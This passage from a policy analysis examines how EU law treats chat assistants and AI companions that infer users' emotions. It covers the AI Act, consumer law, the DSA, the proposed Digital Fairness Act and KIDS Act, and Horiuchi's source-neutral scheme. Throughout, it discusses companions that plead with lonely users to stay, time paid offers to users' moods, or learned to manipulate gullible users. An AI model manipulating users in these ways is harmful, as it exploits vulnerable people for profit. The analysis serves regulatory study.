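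The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that the directive protects. A companion that answers every goodbye with a plea to stay could therefore break consumer law without selling anything. The delays that De Freitas and colleagues measured after such pleas were far too short to count as significant harm under the AI Act.

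The same guidance includes an example close to that of the lonely user. A trader identifies that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life, and uses this information to show them emotion-based ads at a particular time. The Commission says this practice could be illegal, and it doesn't matter whether the trader got the information from a face, a voice or a message.

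The directive also bans aggressive practices, including undue influence. One relevant factor is whether a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". A recent bereavement would easily qualify and months of isolation could, but a single evening alone might not.

The requirement that the trader be aware of the circumstance is hard to apply to chat assistants. The company in the example set its system to look for loneliness, so it can hardly deny being aware of it. A company that trained an assistant to maximise sales, and ended up with one that sells harder to lonely people, could say it knew nothing about any user's mood. That defence would depend on nobody having stored a label for the user's mood, although the effect on users might be the same. An authority could still use the directive's general ban, which doesn't require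 awareness.

Small changes to the facts lead to different results:

| What the companion does | AI Act, manipulation | AI Act, vulnerability | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the upgrade to anyone who reaches the free limit | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Offers it when the user seems lonely | Probably legal; too little harm | Legal according to the Commission | Possibly unfair |
| Begs a lonely user to pay so that it won't suffer | Probably legal; too little harm | Legal according to the Commission | Probably unfair |
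| Begs a user with disabling depression, who spends their savings | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Unfair |

### Which chat assistants the Digital Services Act reaches

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, prohibits online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's categories of sensitive data, such as health or religion. Regulators can enforce this rule without showing that the ad manipulated or harmed anyone.

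It wouldn't help the woman in Lisbon, for three reasons. Loneliness is only a borderline case of health data. The DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform shows in return for payment to promote it, and nobody paid the companion's maker to promote its own upgrade. The companion also probably isn't an online platform, because an online platform stores users' content and makes it available to the public, and her conversations are private.

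Facebook and Instagram are online platforms, so if Meta began using AI chats to target ads there in the EU, it couldn't use a conversation about depression. The rule would apply to an ad on Facebook even if the conversation took place in a separate app.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. The DSA's limits on targeted ads apply to online platforms, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out, and a search engine isn't one. So the designation brought ChatGPT under some of the DSA's most demanding duties but not under its ban on using sensitive data to target ads.

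The duties that do apply could still be useful. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI must undergo independent audits, give access to data, and assess and reduce risks, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. But these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are, they note, only some of ChatGPT's users there. OpenAI may therefore not have to assess the risks to someone who confides in ChatGPT without searching for anything.

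The GDPR's consent requirement for health data fills some of this gap, because it applies to every kind of service.

### Whether these rules make a ban unnecessary

Someone who opposes banning emotion inference from text can argue that EU law already bans the harmful uses. The rules on manipulation and unfair practices apply to text, voices and faces. They restrict how a company uses the emotions it infers, so an assistant can still notice that a user is upset and respond kindly. They also cover scripted manipulation, which a ban on inference would miss.

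The argument that these rules replace a ban is a good one for consumers, but it fails for workers and students, the groups for whom the EU thought a ban was most needed. An employer who infers resentment from someone's emails and quietly passes them over for promotion hasn't manipulated them or sold them anything, so neither set of rules applies.

Even for consumers, protection depends on how well the rules are enforced. Users see an offer but not the reason for its timing, and they cannot compare their offers with those made to a cheerful user. Each may have lost only €20, which is hardly worth a complaint. A regulator would need to know what the company set the system to maximise and what the company's sales tests showed.

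EU consumer law already prohibits many dark patterns, designs that trick people into choices they don't want. Yet 97% of popular platforms use them, according to data cited by the EU's consumer protection chief, Michael McGrath, and reported by Kitson (2026) in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, attributes this to the need for regulators to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. An offer timed to a user's mood is harder to spot than a dark pattern, which is at least visible on the screen, because it looks like any other offer.

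Regulators could create test accounts that differ only in how lonely the user sounds, then compare what the assistant offers each one. This would catch crude targeting cheaply, but an assistant that used months of a user's history would be harder to test.

A ban on inference would also be hard to enforce, because an authority can't easily find out what a language model infers. A narrower rule against using inferred moods to choose or time a commercial offer would be easier to enforce than the present rules, since nobody would have to prove harm or impaired judgement. It would still need an exception for requests, because an ad for a local choir is a reasonable answer when a lonely person asks for clubs to join.

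### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The Commission considered something like that narrower rule. Its 2025 consultation on a new consumer law listed ads that exploit "negative mental states" among the problems to address, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities more generally. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal the Commission published on 11 November 2026 contains no such ban.

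The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Several of its articles bear on emotion inference:

- Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, and ads based on profiling aimed at people the trader knows to be minors. This extends the DSA's limits to services that aren't online platforms, so it would cover ads in ChatGPT.
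- Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to harm consumers whom the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable.
- Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.
- Article 17 would require companies to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI.

This would help the woman in Lisbon less than the list suggests. Article 12 wouldn't help her, since loneliness usually isn't sensitive data. Meineck (2026) complains in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that advertisers could still sort people into categories such as those who think of themselves as losers. Article 13 would matter only if the company charged her more because she was lonely and her loneliness made her vulnerable in the legal sense.

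The proposal's definition of vulnerability could include her, because it covers "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", as well as disability, age and credulity. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights network EDRi, argues that loneliness or exhaustion can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. If that is right, requiring a grave circumstance excludes many of the moments that a company would want to find.

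Articles 12 and 13 also depend on what a trader knows "with reasonable certainty", and traders wouldn't have to process extra data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This gives a company that infers moods a mild incentive to stop recording them, because a stored label could be used as evidence that it knew. The assistant could still adapt its offers without those records.

Article 10 is the most promising of the four for her. It does not require significant harm, and conversation is a companion chatbot's main interface. The authorities and courts would have to decide whether one well-timed offer makes that interface manipulative. Article 17 would help her only if she found a switch and wanted to use it, perhaps on an evening when she least wanted to turn off the companion's warmth. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but Domínguez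 de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models.

The bigger change may be in enforcement, because the Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Central investigation would help with a companion app that takes €20 each from lonely people in 27 countries, because no single national authority would have to build the whole case.

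Industry, by contrast, objects that the proposal overlaps with existing law. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, contrasts the proposal with the Commission's recent promise to cut red tape. Much of the proposal does restate the directive and the guidance on it. But the DSA's limits on ads don't currently apply to ChatGPT, and under Article 12 they would.

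The European Parliament and the national governments had not taken positions when the Commission published the proposal. They could still add a ban on ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which the proposal lacks. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

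## Two proposals for closing the gap: the EU KIDS Act and source-neutral rules

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would protect people mainly as customers. Two other proposals more directly address what the ban on emotion inference leaves out. The European Commission's KIDS Act would restrict how chat assistants behave towards minors, regardless of what the assistants infer. Horiuchi's *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) proposes duties that would apply to the inference itself, whether a system draws it from brain signals, a voice or a typed message.

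Horiuchi's scheme is source-neutral, meaning it applies whenever a system attributes a mental state to a person, whatever data the system used. The EU's rule for platform workers is also source-neutral, but it covers only those workers and bans the inference outright. Horiuchi's scheme would cover everyone and mostly allow the inference under conditions.

### What the KIDS Act would require

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The Commission proposed one on 17 September. It would stop chatbots from acting as "human friends" to minors, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen put it in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

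The main duties are in Article 14, which applies to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Roeingh sets out the most important ones:

- Under Article 14(1)(a), providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- Under Article 14(1)(b), an assistant may not by default use information or analysis derived from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
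- Providers must assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies are exempt from the monitoring.

Article 14 doesn't require significant harm, unlike the AI Act's rules on manipulation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticises that requirement in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) because it often excludes psychological harm.

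None of these duties forbids inferring a feeling. An assistant could notice tonight that a 14-year-old is sad and reply kindly, but it would normally have to start tomorrow's homework session without that knowledge. The word "analysis" seems to cover a saved inference such as "struggles with stress" as well as the messages behind it. According to Recital 32, lasting memory lets these systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

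The safety exception avoids the mistake in New York's bill on minors because it would let the assistant consider a suicidal message from the day before. The exception therefore depends on distress detection, since the provider has to keep the message and recognise that it matters for safety.

Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. An adult who never proves their age would therefore get the same protection as a child. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce Article 14. For ChatGPT, that would presumably be the AI Office.

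### How to measure emotional dependence

A provider would have to predict before release whether its design was likely to turn a child's attachment into dependence, which may take months to appear. A child can return to the same companion every day and find comfort in it without obvious harm. Roeingh points out that the same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

The available measures settle little about teenagers' emotional dependence on AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Among those who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. Half of the regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers. But Galissaire acknowledges that unhappy teenagers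 may be more likely to look for a companion. Many people also spend longer than they would like on things they don't depend on emotionally.

The obvious experiment would give some children a warmer companion than others for several months and count how many in each group became dependent. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve it if the provider already suspected the warmer design was harmful.

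A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by testing what the assistant does. Roeingh's warning signs include a bot that acts hurt when a child says goodbye, claims that nobody could replace it, or discourages other friendships. The regulator could model its tests on the simulated goodbyes used by De Freitas and colleagues. Since Article 14(1)(a) covers designs that are "likely" to create dependence, an authority could treat such behaviour as evidence before a child is harmed.

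This would catch crude tactics but be much less effective against steady warmth, which may well create more dependence than a clumsy plea. Roeingh adds that a bot can feel like a friend just by being consistently empathetic and agreeable, and that Article 14 doesn't expressly address the training that makes models this way. That omission is probably less serious than it sounds, because a provider required to change the behaviour will usually have to change the training too.

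### Whether the KIDS Act covers too much

In a Euronews opinion piece, *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies whose services aren't aimed at children could also face new obligations. For example, Article 14 applies the same duties to general chatbots and companions.

The breadth of the rule on simulated relationships makes sense. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation* argues that general-purpose assistants share the traits that produce dependence, such as flattery and designs that prolong use. The rule requires little of companies whose assistants don't simulate relationships.

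The memory rule is harder to justify for a general assistant. A pupil who uses ChatGPT for maths would have to explain every week which topics are difficult, even though a record of trouble with quadratic equations is unlikely to make anyone emotionally dependent. The words "by default" suggest that somebody could switch memory on, which would help the maths pupil, but a lonely teenager might switch it on too. A narrower rule could let assistants remember schoolwork but bar them from reusing information about feelings and personal matters.

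The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the decision to cover companions and general chatbots together. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wants clearly defined, independently verified duties. In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, published before the proposal, OpenAI argued for targeted, harmonised rules that don't limit access to beneficial tools. Both organisations could support a more precise Article 14, but they would probably favour different versions.

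Galissaire objects that the proposal is too lenient about access. It would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts, but would let them use AI companions if their parents control access. Parents may not be well placed to do this. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

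The European Parliament may try to tighten this. In October 2025 its consumer protection committee backed a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent, according to MLex's *EU Parliament wants EU-wide age limit of 16 for social media* (2025). The EU KIDS Act proposal is still at an early stage. The public could comment until 26 November, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* says a summary of the responses will go to the Parliament and the national governments, which have to agree on the law.

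### UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology

The proposal for source-neutral rules came from a debate about devices that record brain activity. Some legislators have responded with rules for brain data alone. California, for example, protects "neural data" but expressly excludes information that a system infers from other sources.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted on 11 November 2025, is broader. As Horiuchi explains, paragraph 17 calls for applying the Recommendation's ethical principles consistently to neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, and such data can include a typed message.

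Paragraphs 85 and 86 recommend that countries consider treating such data as sensitive personal data. They also address companies that make access to a service conditional on the data, share it without a legal basis or explicit opt-in, or use it to target ads without free and informed consent. The Recommendation isn't binding, but a country could adopt these ideas in its own law. A company might then need consent to target ads based on someone's bad week at work, even if that didn't count as health data.

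Almost any message allows some inference about a mental state, so if a legislator followed the Recommendation literally, a note to a colleague could become as sensitive as a medical record. Paragraph 83 recommends risk-based rules with several tiers, which would reduce this problem, but it doesn't define the tiers.

### Horiuchi's trigger and two kinds of harm

Horiuchi starts with an employer who receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score could come from a wearable device that records brain signals, or from the applicant's writing and old social media posts. If the score's accuracy, the employer and the decision are the same, the applicant has much the same problem in both cases, but laws limited to brain data apply only to the first.

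Horiuchi therefore attaches duties to the attribution that a system makes, and not to all the data that would allow one. The scheme applies if three conditions hold:

1. Technology produces or materially shapes a score, label, profile or other representation, or somebody has configured it to do so.
2. Somebody presents the representation as evidence of what a person thinks, feels or intends, or the system works as if it were.
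3. The representation can reasonably be linked to an identifiable person.

An attribution is covered even if it is false, and a company can't avoid coverage by calling a frustration score "engagement". Covering an attribution doesn't mean the law accepts it as evidence, so an employee can challenge a hostility score without conceding that the software measured anything real.

Attributing an emotion to someone can harm them in two ways. Harm by error happens when an institution relies on a wrong inference, such as when an employer passes over a contented employee because software labelled them resentful. Harm by success happens when the inference is right, or right often enough to be useful, and exposes a secret or helps somebody exploit a weakness. An employer's power over employees makes both kinds of harm worse. The EU's doubts about the science behind emotion recognition and its concern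 about discrimination mostly relate to harm by error, while its concern about privacy also covers harm by success.

Horiuchi requires evidence of accuracy and, separately, limits on intrusion, and a system may need both. A vendor therefore can't use the common defence of answering a complaint about intrusion by making its classifier more accurate, and an employee's consent doesn't make an invalid classifier valid.

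Duties can start before the system infers anything, for instance if a chatbot steers a conversation to draw out signs of depression. They grow when the system attributes an emotional state to the user, and again when somebody uses that attribution. If the steering was kept secret, the user's later consent to that use can't make up for it.

### Seven questions and three tiers

To decide which duties apply, Horiuchi asks seven questions:

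1. Do the three conditions hold?
2. Does the system use its inference to intervene in the person's body, treatment, communication or an important choice, without valid permission or an independent human decision?
3. Is the inference or its use hidden from the person?
4. Does it feed into a major decision, such as one about employment, education or insurance?
5. Would refusing cost the person a lot, with no equivalent alternative?
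6. Is there a heightened risk, such as continuous monitoring, an invasive device, or vulnerability due to age, health or dependence on an institution?
7. Could a mistaken intervention foreseeably cause serious harm that is hard to reverse?

If the answer to the first question is no, the scheme doesn't apply. Otherwise the first step is to check for presumptive prohibition. Let $Q_n$ mean that the answer to question $n$ is yes. Let $C$ mean that the inference concerns a "core attribute", such as mental health, political commitment or an intention, and let $M$ mean that the system adapts to a weakness in order to impair the person's judgement. With $\lor$ for "or" and $\land$ for "and", the practice is presumptively prohibited if

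$$Q_2 \lor \big[(Q_3 \lor Q_5) \land C \land (Q_4 \lor M)\big]$$

So the rule covers a hidden inference about someone's mental health only if it feeds into a major decision or manipulation. "Presumptively" means that anyone who wants an exception has to show, among other things, legal authority, necessity and the lack of a less restrictive option.

A practice that passes this test falls into Tier 3, the strictest, if the answer to question 4, 5 or 7 is yes. It falls into Tier 2 if only the answer to question 6 is yes, and into Tier 1 if none of the four answers is yes.

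### The scheme applied to three assistants

Horiuchi doesn't work through chat assistants in this way, but applying the rules to three examples gives fairly clear answers. The first assistant helps an adult at home, replies more gently to "I'm fine, I'll just finish it tonight" and stores nothing. The second keeps a profile of an adult's moods over several months, which the user knows about and can view. The third is an insurer's drafting assistant that gives managers a weekly frustration score for each employee, which they use when deciding on promotions. The insurer has told its staff about the scores.

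| Question | Softens its tone | Keeps a mood profile | Reports a mood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditions hold | Yes, if its maker built it to respond to moods; otherwise unclear | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Intervention without permission | No | No | No |
| 3. Hidden | No, if the maker explains it | No | No |
| 4. Major decision | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Costly to refuse | No | No | Yes |
| 6. Heightened risk | No | Yes, continuous monitoring | Yes, monitoring and dependence on an employer |
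| 7. Serious, lasting error by an intervention | No | No | No |
| Result | Tier 1, or outside the scheme | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |

Under Tier 1, the maker of the first assistant would have to explain in plain words what the assistant infers and how uncertain that is. It would also have to let users stop the inference without losing an unrelated service. A language model can't literally meet this second requirement, because nobody can switch off its representations of emotion. A company could only train or instruct the assistant not to act on them.

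The second assistant would need the user's explicit, renewable permission, and limits on how long it kept the profile and what else the company did with it. Its maker would have to check the inferences for different groups of people. That check would be valuable because models did worse with people who had a mental health diagnosis in Lubrano and colleagues' small study.

If the company hid the profile and used it to sell voice calls to a user on lonely evenings, the practice could instead be presumptively prohibited. Months of loneliness, unlike a momentary reaction, may well count as a core attribute. The woman in Lisbon would then be better protected than under the AI Act, because nobody would have to prove significant harm. But Horiuchi defines manipulation as adaptation "designed" to exploit a susceptibility, so a company whose assistant had learned the tactic from sales data could argue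 that nobody designed it.

For the third assistant, the insurer would have to show that the score was valid for decisions about promotion. It would also have to offer an alternative that doesn't use the score where feasible, let a human reviewer disregard the score, and allow a works council or regulator to look for patterns. Few vendors could meet the validity requirement today, given how often writers disagreed with models' labels in Li and colleagues' test. The score stays in Tier 3 only because a week's frustration probably counts as a momentary reaction. If the software reported signs of depression or a plan to resign, presumptive prohibition would apply.

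Horiuchi's own example seems to conflict with the formula. Horiuchi puts the score for emotional instability in Tier 3, apparently assuming that the applicant can refuse it without losing much. But an applicant who refused would probably lose the chance of the job, and emotional instability looks like a core attribute, so the formula seems to prohibit the practice. Horiuchi admits that the thresholds are provisional and that companies may classify themselves strategically. If even the main example is open to dispute, companies will have room to argue about their own classification.

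### Whether it would catch ordinary conversation

A rule on all inference of mental states could cover every chat assistant, because following a conversation involves working out what the other person feels. Horiuchi answers that the scheme excludes predicting the next word without assigning a mental meaning to a person, and that the technical ability to make such inferences isn't enough to bring a system under it. A spelling assistant stays outside the scheme unless someone uses its history to profile the user's personality or mental health.

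That works well for a spelling assistant and less well for a language model. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude represents the other speaker's emotion while predicting text, so prediction and emotion inference aren't separate activities. Horiuchi counts a temporary representation if it guides an immediate action, and considers what the system actually does as well as its documentation. On that reading, almost any assistant would fall under the scheme just by giving a gentler reply. Assistants for schoolchildren and employees would start in Tier 2 because of their users' age or dependence, and would need renewable permission just to respond to frustration.

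The best alternative is to regulate only harmful activities, such as manipulation or decisions about someone's job. Horiuchi accepts that this approach should prevail wherever the law can define the harmful act directly. A source-neutral rule adds control over attributions before anyone uses them, including how long a company keeps them, who receives them and whether the person can dispute them.

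This is a good argument for regulating the mood profile and the employer's score, which can be passed from one recipient to another, but not for regulating an inferred feeling that affects one reply and then disappears. The scheme would be easier to defend if it exempted inferences that stay within the conversation but still prohibited manipulation. An employer couldn't use the exemption to collect scores, because a score has to leave the conversation to reach a manager.

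### Whether it would burden distress detection

A classifier that flags a possibly suicidal user clearly meets the three conditions, and it concerns mental health, a core attribute. If the assistant only shows a helpline number, there is no major decision or manipulation, so the practice isn't prohibited. The user's vulnerability would put it in Tier 2.

Tier 2 requires permission, but few people would think to give it in advance, and someone in crisis may refuse it. Horiuchi allows exceptions that have a specific legal basis, if nothing less intrusive would work. California's and New York's laws could provide that basis, but the EU has no equivalent duty to look for suicidal users. A source-neutral law for the EU would need to add an exception for help within the conversation.

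The burden is reasonable for more drastic responses. Alerting a parent would belong in Tier 3 because a mistaken alert can do lasting harm, so it would require independent review and tests of the detector in actual use. A call to the police could even be presumptively prohibited if users didn't know about the monitoring, because it would combine a hidden inference about mental health with a major decision.

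### What each proposal would miss

The KIDS Act wouldn't help the insurer's staff, whose employer knows they are adults. It also wouldn't restrict mood profiles of users who have proved their age. For minors, the memory rule as Roeingh describes it applies to later conversations with the assistant, so it may not stop a tutoring assistant from reporting a student's boredom to a teacher. Horiuchi's scheme would cover that report and put it in Tier 3 if it affected a grade.

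Horiuchi's scheme would not cover manipulation that requires no inference, such as the scripted pleas to stay in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, even if it kept many lonely people talking. Article 14 of the KIDS Act could cover such pleas because its test is a design's likely effect.

Article 14 would also be the better rule for a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage gullible users without anyone labelling them as gullible. A regulator would only have to show that the behaviour was likely to make minors dependent, whereas Horiuchi's scheme would require it to show that something inside the model worked as evidence of gullibility. But adults who had proved their age would have to rely on consumer law if a companion chatbot sent messages begging them to stay.
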